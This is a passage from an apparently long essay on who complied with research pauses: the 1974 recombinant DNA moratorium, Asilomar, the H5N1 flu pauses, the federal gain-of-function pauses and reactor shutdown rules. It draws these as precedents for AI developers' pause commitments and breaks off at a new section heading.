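In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in Science on 26 July 1974, Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. The first was making new plasmids that might give a strain of bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that it did not already have. This included plasmids combining resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature. The second was joining DNA from any animal virus, whether or not it caused cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

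The signatories were less strict about a third and much larger body of work. They asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans to join fragments of ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, even though the committee warned that many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses.

Members of the committee later gave two reasons for taking a softer line on animal DNA than on the virus and antibiotic experiments, which Grace takes from *Genetic Alchemy*, Sheldon Krimsky's history of the controversy. Baltimore said the choice was strategic. Other scientists would accept the case against the virus and antibiotic experiments without much thought, but the case against animal DNA was vaguer, and a strong line on it would have made the whole statement harder to accept. Richard Roblin, another signatory, argued that concern should be based on what scientists knew. They had reasonable expectations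 about how a tumour virus might behave inside a bacterium and none about an unknown stretch of animal DNA. Roblin's argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, because the signatories were worried precisely because nobody could fully predict the properties of the new molecules.

The halt began at once, so it needed no trigger, but it did need a condition for ending, which the signatories worded in two ways. Near the start of the letter, they asked colleagues to wait until the hazards were "better evaluated" or until adequate methods existed to stop the molecules from spreading. In the last paragraph, they asked colleagues not to start such experiments until "attempts" to evaluate the hazards had been made and there was "some resolution" of the outstanding questions. The second version is easier to satisfy and, read literally, doesn't cover experiments already running. Neither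 version specifies a date, a test or a person who would decide. The signatories did ask for an international meeting early in 1975 and for the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

Anthropic's 2023 policy was far more exact about how a pause would end, but the 1974 signatories asked for a pause that would start immediately and apply to them too.

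### Whose work stopped

The other signatories were Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. At least four of the eleven had already done recombinant work, which the letter cites. Cohen and Boyer had made plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance and, with others, a plasmid containing frog DNA. Hogness, Davis and Boyer had unpublished results with DNA from fruit flies.

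The committee's request restricted only part of this work. It called only for careful thought before experiments with animal DNA, so the frog and fruit fly work could continue. But Cohen and Boyer could not make new plasmids that put resistance into a strain that lacked it, or that created a combination of resistances unknown in nature, without going against their own request. They had opened the field with this kind of work, although the letter does not show which further experiments of this kind they had scheduled.

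A sceptic could say that the signatories exempted most of what they were doing. Baltimore's strategic explanation is compatible with this, since he wanted the acceptance of scientists who were doing the same kind of work. Berg later said he was struck by how readily scientists saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, who had first raised the alarm, admitted that he was free to worry because his own career did not depend on the technique.

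Berg had set aside his SV40 experiment about two years before the 1974 letter, with no condition for resuming, so the letter did not stop it. People often cite this sacrifice, which was a real one, as what gave the letter its moral weight. The letter asked everybody else to accept the restraint Berg had already accepted, which also meant that nobody would overtake him while he waited.

The most direct testimony that the restrictions held back research comes from Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who ran the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory. In a later interview he said he had been depressed because he could not see when "we" would be able to start "our experiments". He put the eventual delay at a couple of years, during which he thought about regulations instead of science. That is longer than the moratorium, so it must include the wait for official rules afterwards. Watson didn't name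 the experiments, and by the time he spoke he had long since turned against the restrictions and had some reason to make them sound burdensome. Still, he was a signatory, and he said he had wanted to do work and could not.

The moratorium bound the scientists who called for it, but it covered a narrow range of work, and the evidence that it stopped them is weaker than the moratorium's reputation suggests. Cohen and Boyer had work under way that the letter restricted, and Watson says he had experiments waiting. Hogness and Davis seem to have lost little, at least in the work the letter cites. Leaving Berg aside, neither the letter nor Grace's case study identifies a particular experiment by the other five signatories that stopped.

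### Who says that scientists complied

The standard accounts agree that scientists fully complied with the 1974 moratorium. It covered only two kinds of recombinant DNA research, a limit that later accounts often omit. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists but says that the moratorium was "universally observed". Grace also calls compliance universal.

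Grace's evidence for this comes from Berg. She cites an article he wrote with Maxine Singer in 1995 and another he wrote alone in 2004, apparently *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), and both use the same two words as the National Library of Medicine. These accounts may therefore agree only because they all repeat Berg's judgement. Berg was as well placed as anyone to hear of a breach, but the moratorium's success was also his own. Nobody enforced the moratorium, and none of these accounts mentions an inspection or a survey of laboratories. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced Grace's study, warned that nobody had separately vetted the study's basic conclusions.

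Other evidence also suggests that the moratorium held. In their statement on the conference that ended it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) referred to the "present, more limited conduct of research in this field". They were again describing their own moratorium, but within months and to readers who knew what was going on in the laboratories. The critics are more useful witnesses because they had no wish to flatter the organisers. Boyer called the conference a nightmare, and Cohen compared the way the organisers handled the issue to a witch hunt. In the passages Grace quotes, they complain of shouting, of scientists afraid to speak their minds and of organisers who steamrollered the meeting, but not of others breaking the moratorium while they waited.

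Incentives also made an open breach of the moratorium unlikely. A scientist who cloned a tumour virus in the autumn of 1974 would have wanted credit for it, but publishing the result would have revealed the breach to everyone in the field. Scientists could still have breached the moratorium in experiments that failed or that they kept secret.

Evidence from outside the United States is weaker still. The signatories addressed scientists throughout the world, and the British journal Nature also printed their appeal. By Krimsky's count, more than fifty foreign scientists came to the conference. In Britain, a working party of the Advisory Board for the Research Councils had already reported on such experiments, and the government presented its report to Parliament in January 1975. This shows that researchers and officials abroad took the matter seriously, but not what happened in each country's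 laboratories. Nobody seems to have broken the claim down by country, so "universally" is a strong word to use.

Some cases were bound to be doubtful too. Researchers who wanted to combine two kinds of resistance had to judge for themselves whether the combination already existed in nature. Anyone who wrongly decided that it did would have broken the terms without realizing it.

### How the halt ended at Asilomar

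The meeting that the signatories had asked for took place at Asilomar in February 1975. About 140 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and a sizeable group of journalists. Three of the five organisers, Berg, Baltimore and Roblin, had signed the letter, and they helped draft the terms on which the halt would end. The other two organisers were Singer and the British biologist Sydney Brenner.

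The organisers meant to issue recommendations in their own name and avoid a vote, because they thought they would lose it. On the last evening, several lawyers spoke. One of them, Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked to be invited, explained that scientists could be liable if their experiments harmed someone, and that labour inspectors might have authority over their laboratories. Berg thought this changed the outcome, since afterwards nobody could leave without recommending something. The next morning Brenner asked for a vote, and Berg agreed to a show of hands on each paragraph of the draft. According to one observer, no more than five or six people ever voted against a paragraph.

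Cohen remembered that he and Watson, both signatories of the original letter, were among those who raised their hands against the statement. Cohen objected to letting the organisers write up a "consensus" after everyone had gone home, and some participants did complain that the published version differed from what they had approved. Watson by then opposed any regulation. So the signatories had split, and the dissenters we know of wanted fewer restrictions, not a longer halt. The executive committee of the academy's Assembly of Life Sciences approved the final statement on 20 May 1975.

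Berg and colleagues reported that most of the work should go ahead, provided that scientists used suitable safeguards, and they matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk:

- Minimal risk called for ordinary good practice in a clinical laboratory, such as wearing coats and not eating at the bench.
- Low risk added restricted access, safety cabinets for work likely to produce airborne droplets, and a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth.
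- Moderate risk required gloves, laboratories kept at lower air pressure than their surroundings, and bacteria or plasmids with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
- High risk required air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, and bacteria that rigorous tests had shown could not grow elsewhere.

Some experiments remained off limits with the containment then available: cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

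Whether this met the 1974 condition depends on which wording one applies. The hazards were hardly "better evaluated". Berg and colleagues admitted that evaluation had proved extremely difficult, that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and that nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. Baltimore later said the discussions had left the risk unclear. Adequate methods of preventing spread were only partly ready. Physical containment existed, but the weakened bacteria the organisers relied on most were still under development, and the organisers expected to have them "in the near future". This did meet the looser closing condition, which asked for attempts at evaluation and some resolution of the questions.

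The organisers, however, carried the unmet part of the condition over into the new rules. Putting the cancer-causing part of a tumour virus into bacteria now required weakened bacteria that did not yet exist, so that work remained halted in practice. The rules also explicitly kept the toxin experiments on hold. During the moratorium, researchers had only had to weigh work with animal DNA carefully, but Asilomar required moderate-risk containment and weakened bacteria for DNA from mammals and birds. Frog and fruit-fly DNA, which several signatories were working with, needed only low-risk laboratories and the safest bacteria then available.

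The scientists who called for the moratorium tightened the rules for ending it, which people who have grown tired of a halt do not usually do. This is the best reason to think the moratorium ended on something like its own terms. Fear of liability and legislation helps explain why it did.

The Asilomar statement also bears on whether pause triggers are new. It sorted experiments by danger, tied each class to a level of containment, and ruled out experiments for which no adequate containment existed. Anthropic's first scaling policy has the same structure. The main difference is that a biologist could usually classify an experiment in advance from the DNA that went into it, while an AI developer has to train a model and test it to learn which level applies.

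### The NIH guidelines and the people who broke them

The Asilomar statement urged scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies had drawn up their own codes, but it was not binding. In the United States, the advisory committee that the letter had requested took on the task of drafting a code. It first met on 28 February 1975, within days of the conference. Forty-eight biologists petitioned against its July 1975 draft, complaining that it substantially lowered the safety standards the scientific community had thought necessary. After further drafts and public hearings, NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

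The NIH guidelines were not law, but an institution that broke them could lose its NIH grants, and NIH at first made institutions sign an agreement to comply. Researchers without NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines. But David Baltimore estimated that NIH then supplied more than 90 per cent of research funds, and two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, insisted on the same rules. Outside authorities could go further, as in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month ban on such research at Harvard and MIT, later extended it to six months, and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

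The known breaches were of these guidelines, not the moratorium. In 1977, UCSF researchers trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and the university kept its funding. In 1980, Martin Cline of UCLA put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost some of his federal grant money and gave up a senior post.

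These cases complicate the claim that everyone complied in 1974. Some breaches came to light once there were official rules, a regulator and a record of who had approved what. None of these existed during the moratorium, so breaches then may have gone unnoticed. But there may also have been none, because the moratorium lasted only seven months and covered a technique that few people had yet mastered, whereas by 1977 several groups were racing to clone insulin, a valuable drug. Both explanations are plausible, and nothing in the record shows which is right.

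### A small field with little money in it

The usual objection to using 1974 as a precedent for AI is that restraint was easy then. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would be much harder to reach than it had been at Asilomar, because the scientific community had grown and commercial pressure had sharpened competition. About 140 scientists attended Asilomar, and most of the Americans among them depended on the same funder.

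Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* uses Berg's remarks to apply the objection to AI. Most of the scientists involved in 1974 worked in public institutions and could therefore get together and speak their minds, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies. The comparison with AI is Quartz's, not Berg's. His remarks appear to come from a 2008 essay in Nature about science in general. He wrote that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public about regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

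After the guidelines came out, some members of Congress wanted to prohibit recombinant DNA research altogether, and Berg spent a good deal of time there arguing against them. In his admittedly cynical account, the threat ended because of Genentech, the company Boyer helped start, rather than the scientists' arguments. Its founding and first sale of shares convinced people that the technique was worth money.

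In 2000, many of the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference met there again, with historians, philosophers and lawyers. According to Blue and Hogan (2024) in *Getting democracy wrong*, the group concluded that the 1975 approach was no longer suitable, partly because commercial interests in genomics had created conflicts that undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

The objection needs some qualification. The signatories had little money at stake, but they were competing to be first in a field that was clearly going to be very important, and a delay of several months could decide who made a discovery. Mertz lost a thesis project. One journalist at Asilomar thought the scientists there could see that their careers, which had suddenly taken off, were about to be stifled. When companies entered the field, they followed guidelines that did not bind them. Berg said that industry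 complied more fully than almost any university, because companies could afford secure laboratories and feared that their neighbours would picket them if they cut corners.

That last point helps AI developers less than it seems to. The companies followed rules about how to do the work, and a secure laboratory let them carry on and make money. Nobody asked a company to forgo a profitable experiment. The moratorium did ask people to stop, but they were academics. Unlike either group, an AI developer that met its own condition for pausing would have to stop with a commercial product to release and rivals who had promised nothing.

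According to Distillations, a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he had made the right decision. He answered that it had been right in that time and place, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over. Singer reportedly said that she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years. Biologists called a halt to some of their own experiments again in 2012, when influenza researchers declared a moratorium.

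## Whom did the pauses on research that makes viruses more dangerous stop?

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The virus did not spread from person to person, so they had probably caught it from birds. By late 2011 two laboratories had altered it to pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier ran one, at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, ran the other. NIH had paid for both studies.

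Before either team published, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the two papers. The board recommended that Science and Nature leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously in favor of publishing one revised paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). By then the researchers had stopped some of their experiments.

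### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced in both journals that for 60 days they would pause research on highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to viruses more transmissible in mammals. They would also do no experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The announcement did not mention delaying the two papers, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The pause therefore applied to follow-up experiments, not to the ones that had caused the alarm.

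The signatories wrote that governments needed time to respond and that scientists needed to explain the benefits of the work. Fouchier acknowledged another motive, the fear that a government would stop the research. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded both studies, said the researchers had not wanted an open-ended moratorium. ScienceInsider reported that the pause was partly modeled on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

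Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, welcomed the pause but doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in 60 days. In mid-February experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended that the moratorium continue until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. The flu researchers, who had been free to restart on 20 March, agreed to wait until this condition was met, which only governments could do.

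By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had met the condition and others were close. A Dutch commission had advised that the safety measures in Erasmus's original permit were still appropriate. Canada's public health agency had decided that such viruses needed the highest level of containment, and the United States was still deciding. The three thought it unreasonable to wait for every country. On 23 January 2013, after 369 days, the 39 original signatories and one newcomer declared the moratorium over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013).

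The WHO meeting had not specified which authorities had to decide, or how many. The signatories applied the condition country by country. They told scientists not to restart where the government had not yet decided, which at that point included the United States and American-funded work abroad. This reading was fair, since each laboratory answers to its own government, but it was also convenient, and it left the public in countries still deliberating exposed to any accident in countries that had already decided.

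### Who kept to the flu moratorium

Medical Xpress (2013) reported that Fouchier planned to begin new experiments within weeks, with European money. According to GBH's *Feds set new rules for controversial bird flu research* (2013), Dutch researchers had restarted by mid-February. In Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*, Fouchier was asked why the group had not waited for the largest funder of such research. He replied, "If this had been the Netherlands, would the U.S. wait?"

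Kawaoka could not restart his H5N1 transmission work because NIH funded it. He had signed the declaration that the moratorium was over, but MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self imposed moratorium* reported that he told reporters he had to wait for the US government to settle its guidelines. Fauci, the head of NIH's infectious-disease institute, insisted that the government had no moratorium. He and NIH director Collins wrote in a joint statement that US-funded researchers had "agreed not to resume" until the new rules were final. Kawaoka's account suggests that he had little choice. He had stopped voluntarily, but by the end the halt was his funder's decision.

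The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued the new rules on 21 February 2013. NIH could now fund experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals only if they met seven criteria and had been reviewed at department level. Two of the criteria were that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. Fauci told the Associated Press that the original ferret experiments would have passed.

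The flu moratorium stopped two of its own signatories, Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the evidence for this is better than for most of the scientists who signed in 1974. Both had the laboratories to continue and wanted to. In October 2012 they published a list of experiments they hoped to do, such as finding further mutations that adapt the virus to mammals and testing its spread in guinea pigs. Fouchier restarted soon after the moratorium ended. The Dutch commission had given its favourable advice in March 2012, so he waited about ten months after his own country's conditions had become fairly clear.

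The pause was easier for signatories who had no such experiment planned. The evidence that signatories complied also comes largely from the researchers and their funders, as it did in 1974, although neither CIDRAP nor Epstein reports a breach. NIH had announced on the first day that it and other US agencies would abide by the moratorium, which made it hard for a laboratory that depended on American grants to break it.

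### What the White House paused in 2014

In June 2014 an accident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed as many as 75 of its scientists to anthrax. A few weeks later, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, Food and Drug Administration staff found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. Government workers had also accidentally contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these incidents involved making a pathogen more dangerous, but they showed that the best-equipped laboratories in the country made serious mistakes.

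A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged a curb on creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such work was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were hard to estimate because its results were often unexpected.

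On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make any influenza virus, or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the respiratory tract. The pause did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, or tests on natural viruses that were unlikely to enhance them.

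The pause had no trigger written in advance. Officials imposed it in response to accidents in a neighbouring field. But it was set to end once the government had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, which officials expected to take 12 months.

The pause affected existing contracts and grants differently. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced that the agency would provide no new or continuation funding for work under the pause. A month later, the U.S. government (2014) explained that it had stopped affected contract work, while researchers with grants were subject only to a "voluntary pause". A scientist halfway through a year's grant could therefore lawfully finish that year's experiments, but could not count on the next instalment to continue them. NIH still accepted applications for the paused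 kind of research and told reviewers not to mark them down for it. Its staff might then help an applicant redirect the project towards experiments the pause did not cover.

The pause did not bind privately funded research. NIH addressed its request for voluntary restraint to researchers who already had funding. Epstein points out that the executive branch cannot restrict work that private organisations fund and carry out unless a statute gives it the power.

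In 2012 the scientists who signed the letter stopped their own work. In 2014 the White House wrote the terms and its grantees stopped. The government lost something too, since the pause applied to its own laboratories and federal agencies gave up research they had thought worth paying for. But the officials who wrote the terms did not put aside experiments of their own. The 2014 pause is therefore better evidence about how well an outside order holds than about whether people follow limits they write for themselves. It held until the government adopted a new policy, which took 38 months instead of 12.

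In the two cases with a public record, scientists lost experiments but not their livelihoods, and NIH redirected the money to other research within the same award.

### How many projects stopped

Accounts differ on how many projects the pause affected and how many were later exempted. NIH's first list had 18 projects, which the government described in November 2014 as ones that "might" include paused experiments. NIH had written to ask the lead scientists to judge whether the pause applied, and it expected the number to change. *Global Pandemics* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, still gave 18 projects and added that seven had later received exemptions. Other accounts give 21 projects and ten exemptions.

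Both counts leave eleven projects without an exemption. The most likely explanation is that the smaller count is earlier or less complete, and that NIH added three projects after its first list and three more exemptions followed. This is an inference from the totals, which don't show whether the three added projects were the ones that received the additional exemptions. The share of affected projects that obtained an exemption was 39 per cent on the smaller count and 48 per cent on the larger.

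A scientist who wanted an exemption first contacted the official managing the grant or contract. Agency staff considered whether the pause covered the experiments and, if it did, whether they were "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". If staff thought they might be, the head of the agency decided in writing. Epstein stresses the word "urgently", which meant that research that was necessary but not urgent had to wait for the new policy.

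Such a high rate of exemption is surprising given how strict the test was. The pause may have covered much work on current threats, since MERS was then killing people in the Middle East. The officials who granted exemptions also led the agencies that had chosen to fund the projects, and they could grant them without needing any outside body to agree.

Projects could also avoid the pause without an exemption, if the funding agency decided that they did not meet the definition.

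### The dispute over the definition

The Asilomar rules depended on what went into an experiment, while the 2014 pause depended on what was likely to come out. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a virus's properties before making it, and that if they could, the experiment would be pointless. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, because it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have begun. He is right, but such a rule depends heavily on the judgment of whoever makes the forecast.

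The best-known case involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that had an NIH grant to study the risk of new coronaviruses emerging from bats. Its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology made chimeras, viruses that combine parts of several others, by putting spike proteins from newly found bat coronaviruses onto a bat virus called WIV1. Spike proteins let a virus attach to cells, and the partners planned to test the chimeras in mice that had the human version of the receptor the spike attaches to.

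The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, a persistent critic of this research, obtained NIH's emails about the grant. It reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that the laboratory built two chimeras in September 2015, during the pause, and that EcoHealth told NIH about them the following May. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's director, argued that the pause did not apply because the viruses resembled SARS but were not SARS, and because nobody had shown that WIV1 infected humans. He promised to stop if any of the new viruses became more harmful.

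A committee of scientists from the NIH institute that funded the grant discussed the matter by email. One wrote that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the proposed chimeras based on MERS carried more risk, but that Daszak had the right stopping rules in place. On 7 July 2016 NIH told EcoHealth that the work could go ahead, provided that the researchers stopped at once and notified NIH if any chimera grew more than ten times as much as the original virus.

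This was a small numerical pause trigger, and it failed. According to U.S. Right to Know, EcoHealth's report for the fifth year of the grant showed that one chimera had become far more infectious than WIV1 in the altered mice and had at times exceeded the limit. The government suspended EcoHealth's grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had not immediately stopped the research and reported it. Epstein describes the tenfold limit as applying to growth in culture, which leaves some room to argue about whether results in mice met it. NIH relied on EcoHealth to notice that its results had met the condition and to act on them.

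These viruses were too genetically different from SARS-CoV-2 to have become it, as even U.S. Right to Know accepts. The dispute is about whether the research belonged under the pause. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers biologist who has long opposed such experiments, calls NIH's approval a clear violation. Epstein thinks NIH was within its rights because the definition required so much judgement. When Senator Rand Paul and Fauci shouted at each other about the grant at a hearing in July 2021, Paul was using "gain-of-function" to mean any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci was using it to mean work that met the government's criteria for extra review.

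Epstein's defence is reasonable on the wording, since one could honestly doubt whether a bat relative of SARS was a "SARS virus". It is less persuasive on the procedure, because the committee relied on the grantee's assurances and, according to U.S. Right to Know, did not seek a formal risk assessment even after members had raised doubts.

### How P3CO review replaced the pause

The review the White House had promised included two public symposia, a risk-benefit analysis by the contractor Gryphon Scientific, and recommendations from the biosecurity advisory board in May 2016. On 9 January 2017, the White House science office told departments what kind of review process they needed before funding such work again. HHS adopted its version on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted its funding pause the same day. The pause formally continued for departments without their own review process, and no other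 department set one up.

The new process, potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight (P3CO), applied to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines these as pathogens made more transmissible or more virulent, and as a result likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among humans and to cause serious illness or death. The definition covered any kind of pathogen, not just three. But a virus made more dangerous to mammals no longer qualified unless it was also likely to endanger people on a large scale. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt, although the advisory board had wanted them reviewed too if they produced such a pathogen.

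A proposal passed through these steps:

1. Outside scientists judged its merit as usual. If they noticed that it might involve an enhanced pathogen, an official recorded the fact, and they were not to let it affect their score.
2. NIH staff checked each proposal that they were considering for funding against the definition.
3. If it met the definition, NIH referred it to HHS with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks.
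4. A review group from several disciplines weighed it against eight criteria. These included whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic, whether the potential benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method would work as well.
5. The group reported that the project was acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable with changes to the experiments or extra precautions.
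6. NIH made the funding decision and reported it to HHS and the White House science office.

Under the White House guidance, a rejection by the review group barred funding, but an approval only permitted it. The guidance required a project to satisfy all eight principles. Epstein notes that HHS turned the principles into criteria for reviewers to "consider", which may have let reviewers approve a project that failed one principle because it did well on others. Nobody has shown that this affected a decision.

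The definition mattered more because staff at the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to send it for review. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a record kept by HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, lists four reviews since 2017. Two were of projects that the pause had interrupted, both on how bird flu viruses become transmissible. NIH referred them in 2018, the review group approved them with changes, and NIH released the money in 2019. NIH funding for both has since ended.

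The group judged the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two projects, referred in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. NIH funded only the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2022 that the group approved all of the first three projects, the third with extra precautions, and that the third then switched to safer methods. HHS's record is later and more direct, and according to it the review stopped work that researchers had proposed and other scientists had found worthwhile.

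The two projects approved in 2018 are the only paused ones known to have gone through P3CO review. There is no record of what happened to the other nine that had no exemption. Some may have fallen outside the new definition, and others may have finished or moved on to different questions during the three-year pause.

### Why so few reviews

According to Epstein, people who had helped draft the policy were surprised that it led to only four reviews in about seven years. He compares that figure with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but their answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research, while fewer than one project a year was reviewed.

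Epstein offers two explanations and finds neither reassuring. The respondents may have thought the definition much broader than it was, or most of the research that met it may never have reached the reviewers. Scientists may also have dropped or redesigned projects to avoid review, in which case the low number of reviews would partly be a sign that the process worked. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many projects researchers had withdrawn after referral, so the number of reviews does not show whether the process deterred researchers or they evaded it.

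Congress had already ordered the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, to examine whether HHS's oversight adequately addressed the safety and security risks of this research. On the day the process started, experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* had welcomed the framework but thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

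### The second federal halt

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, which renamed the category "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" and combined its rules with those for other research that someone could misuse. Like its predecessors, the policy covered only government-funded work. Epstein mainly criticizes it for dropping the requirement that a pathogen could plausibly cause a pandemic even without the research. Without that requirement, the government could fund the creation of a pathogen that could realistically spread only by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

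A year later, in May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" under a wider definition, and he promised new rules within months. The government missed its deadlines, as Reason (2025) reported that September. It issued the rules on 20 July 2026 in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced both the 2024 policy and the P3CO guidance.

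The 2026 policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, if serious harm to society could follow. The results include making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist treatment, and reviving an extinct one. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Agencies may fund work that could produce one of the seven results only after an independent review body has confirmed that it falls outside the ban. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks (quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign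 collaboration*).

Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already suspended would remain paused until the agency had set its requirements and the review body existed. The review body was due by 18 October and guidance to institutions by 17 November, although another passage gave departments until mid-January 2027 to finish their guidance. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by the end of November 2026. By then the suspension would have lasted about eighteen months, and the suspended scientists could do nothing to meet the conditions for ending it.

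The policy also has a pause trigger for work in progress. If a project may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report such work, the scientist and the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. As in EcoHealth's case, the person who runs the experiment has to notice the problem first. But the policy now sets the penalty in advance, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

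Institutions that take federal money must also report any such work they do with private money. Those that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures and warned that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for funds. They still need federal clearance to hold certain listed pathogens. In a footnote, officials conceded that stopping this research at every American institution would require a new law.

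## Who decides when a nuclear reactor must shut down?

Every commercial nuclear reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however it is funded, so the NRC can stop private companies from running one. Federal health officials had no such power over privately funded virus research. Each licence contains operating limits called technical specifications, and an operator that breaches certain of them must shut down without waiting for an instruction. The NRC can also order a shutdown when it no longer has reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, even if the operator has kept to every specification.

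### Limits that the operator proposes

The rule on technical specifications dates from 1968, and its current text is in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR, *Technical specifications*). A company applying to run a reactor must propose its own specifications and summarise the reasons for them. It derives them from its safety analysis of how the plant would behave in an accident. If the analysis assumes a maximum pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch in the cooling system, for example, that figure becomes the limit. The NRC may add any specifications it thinks appropriate. According to the NRC, the approved set becomes an attachment to the operating licence.

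Three kinds of limit can stop a reactor:

- A safety limit protects one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material. An operator that exceeds one must shut down and may not restart until the NRC authorises it.
- A limiting safety system setting is the point at which an automatic device intervenes, chosen so that it corrects the problem before the plant reaches a safety limit. If the device doesn't work, the operator must act, and may have to shut down.
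- A limiting condition for operation names the least equipment that a plant needs to run safely. An operator that falls short must shut down, or follow the remedies that the specifications permit, until the plant meets the condition again. The rule does not require the NRC's approval to restart.

Operators propose these limits, but the NRC and the industry have largely settled the form they take. Since 1995 the rule has required limiting conditions for instruments that detect serious damage to the cooling system's pressure barrier, conditions that the accident analysis assumes, equipment that would prevent an accident or make it less severe, and anything else that experience or risk calculations show to matter for public safety. NRC's *Technical Specifications* (1995) cites recommendations from both the agency's staff and an industry subcommittee. Reactor manufacturers also have standard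 specifications.

### How long a plant may run with a broken generator

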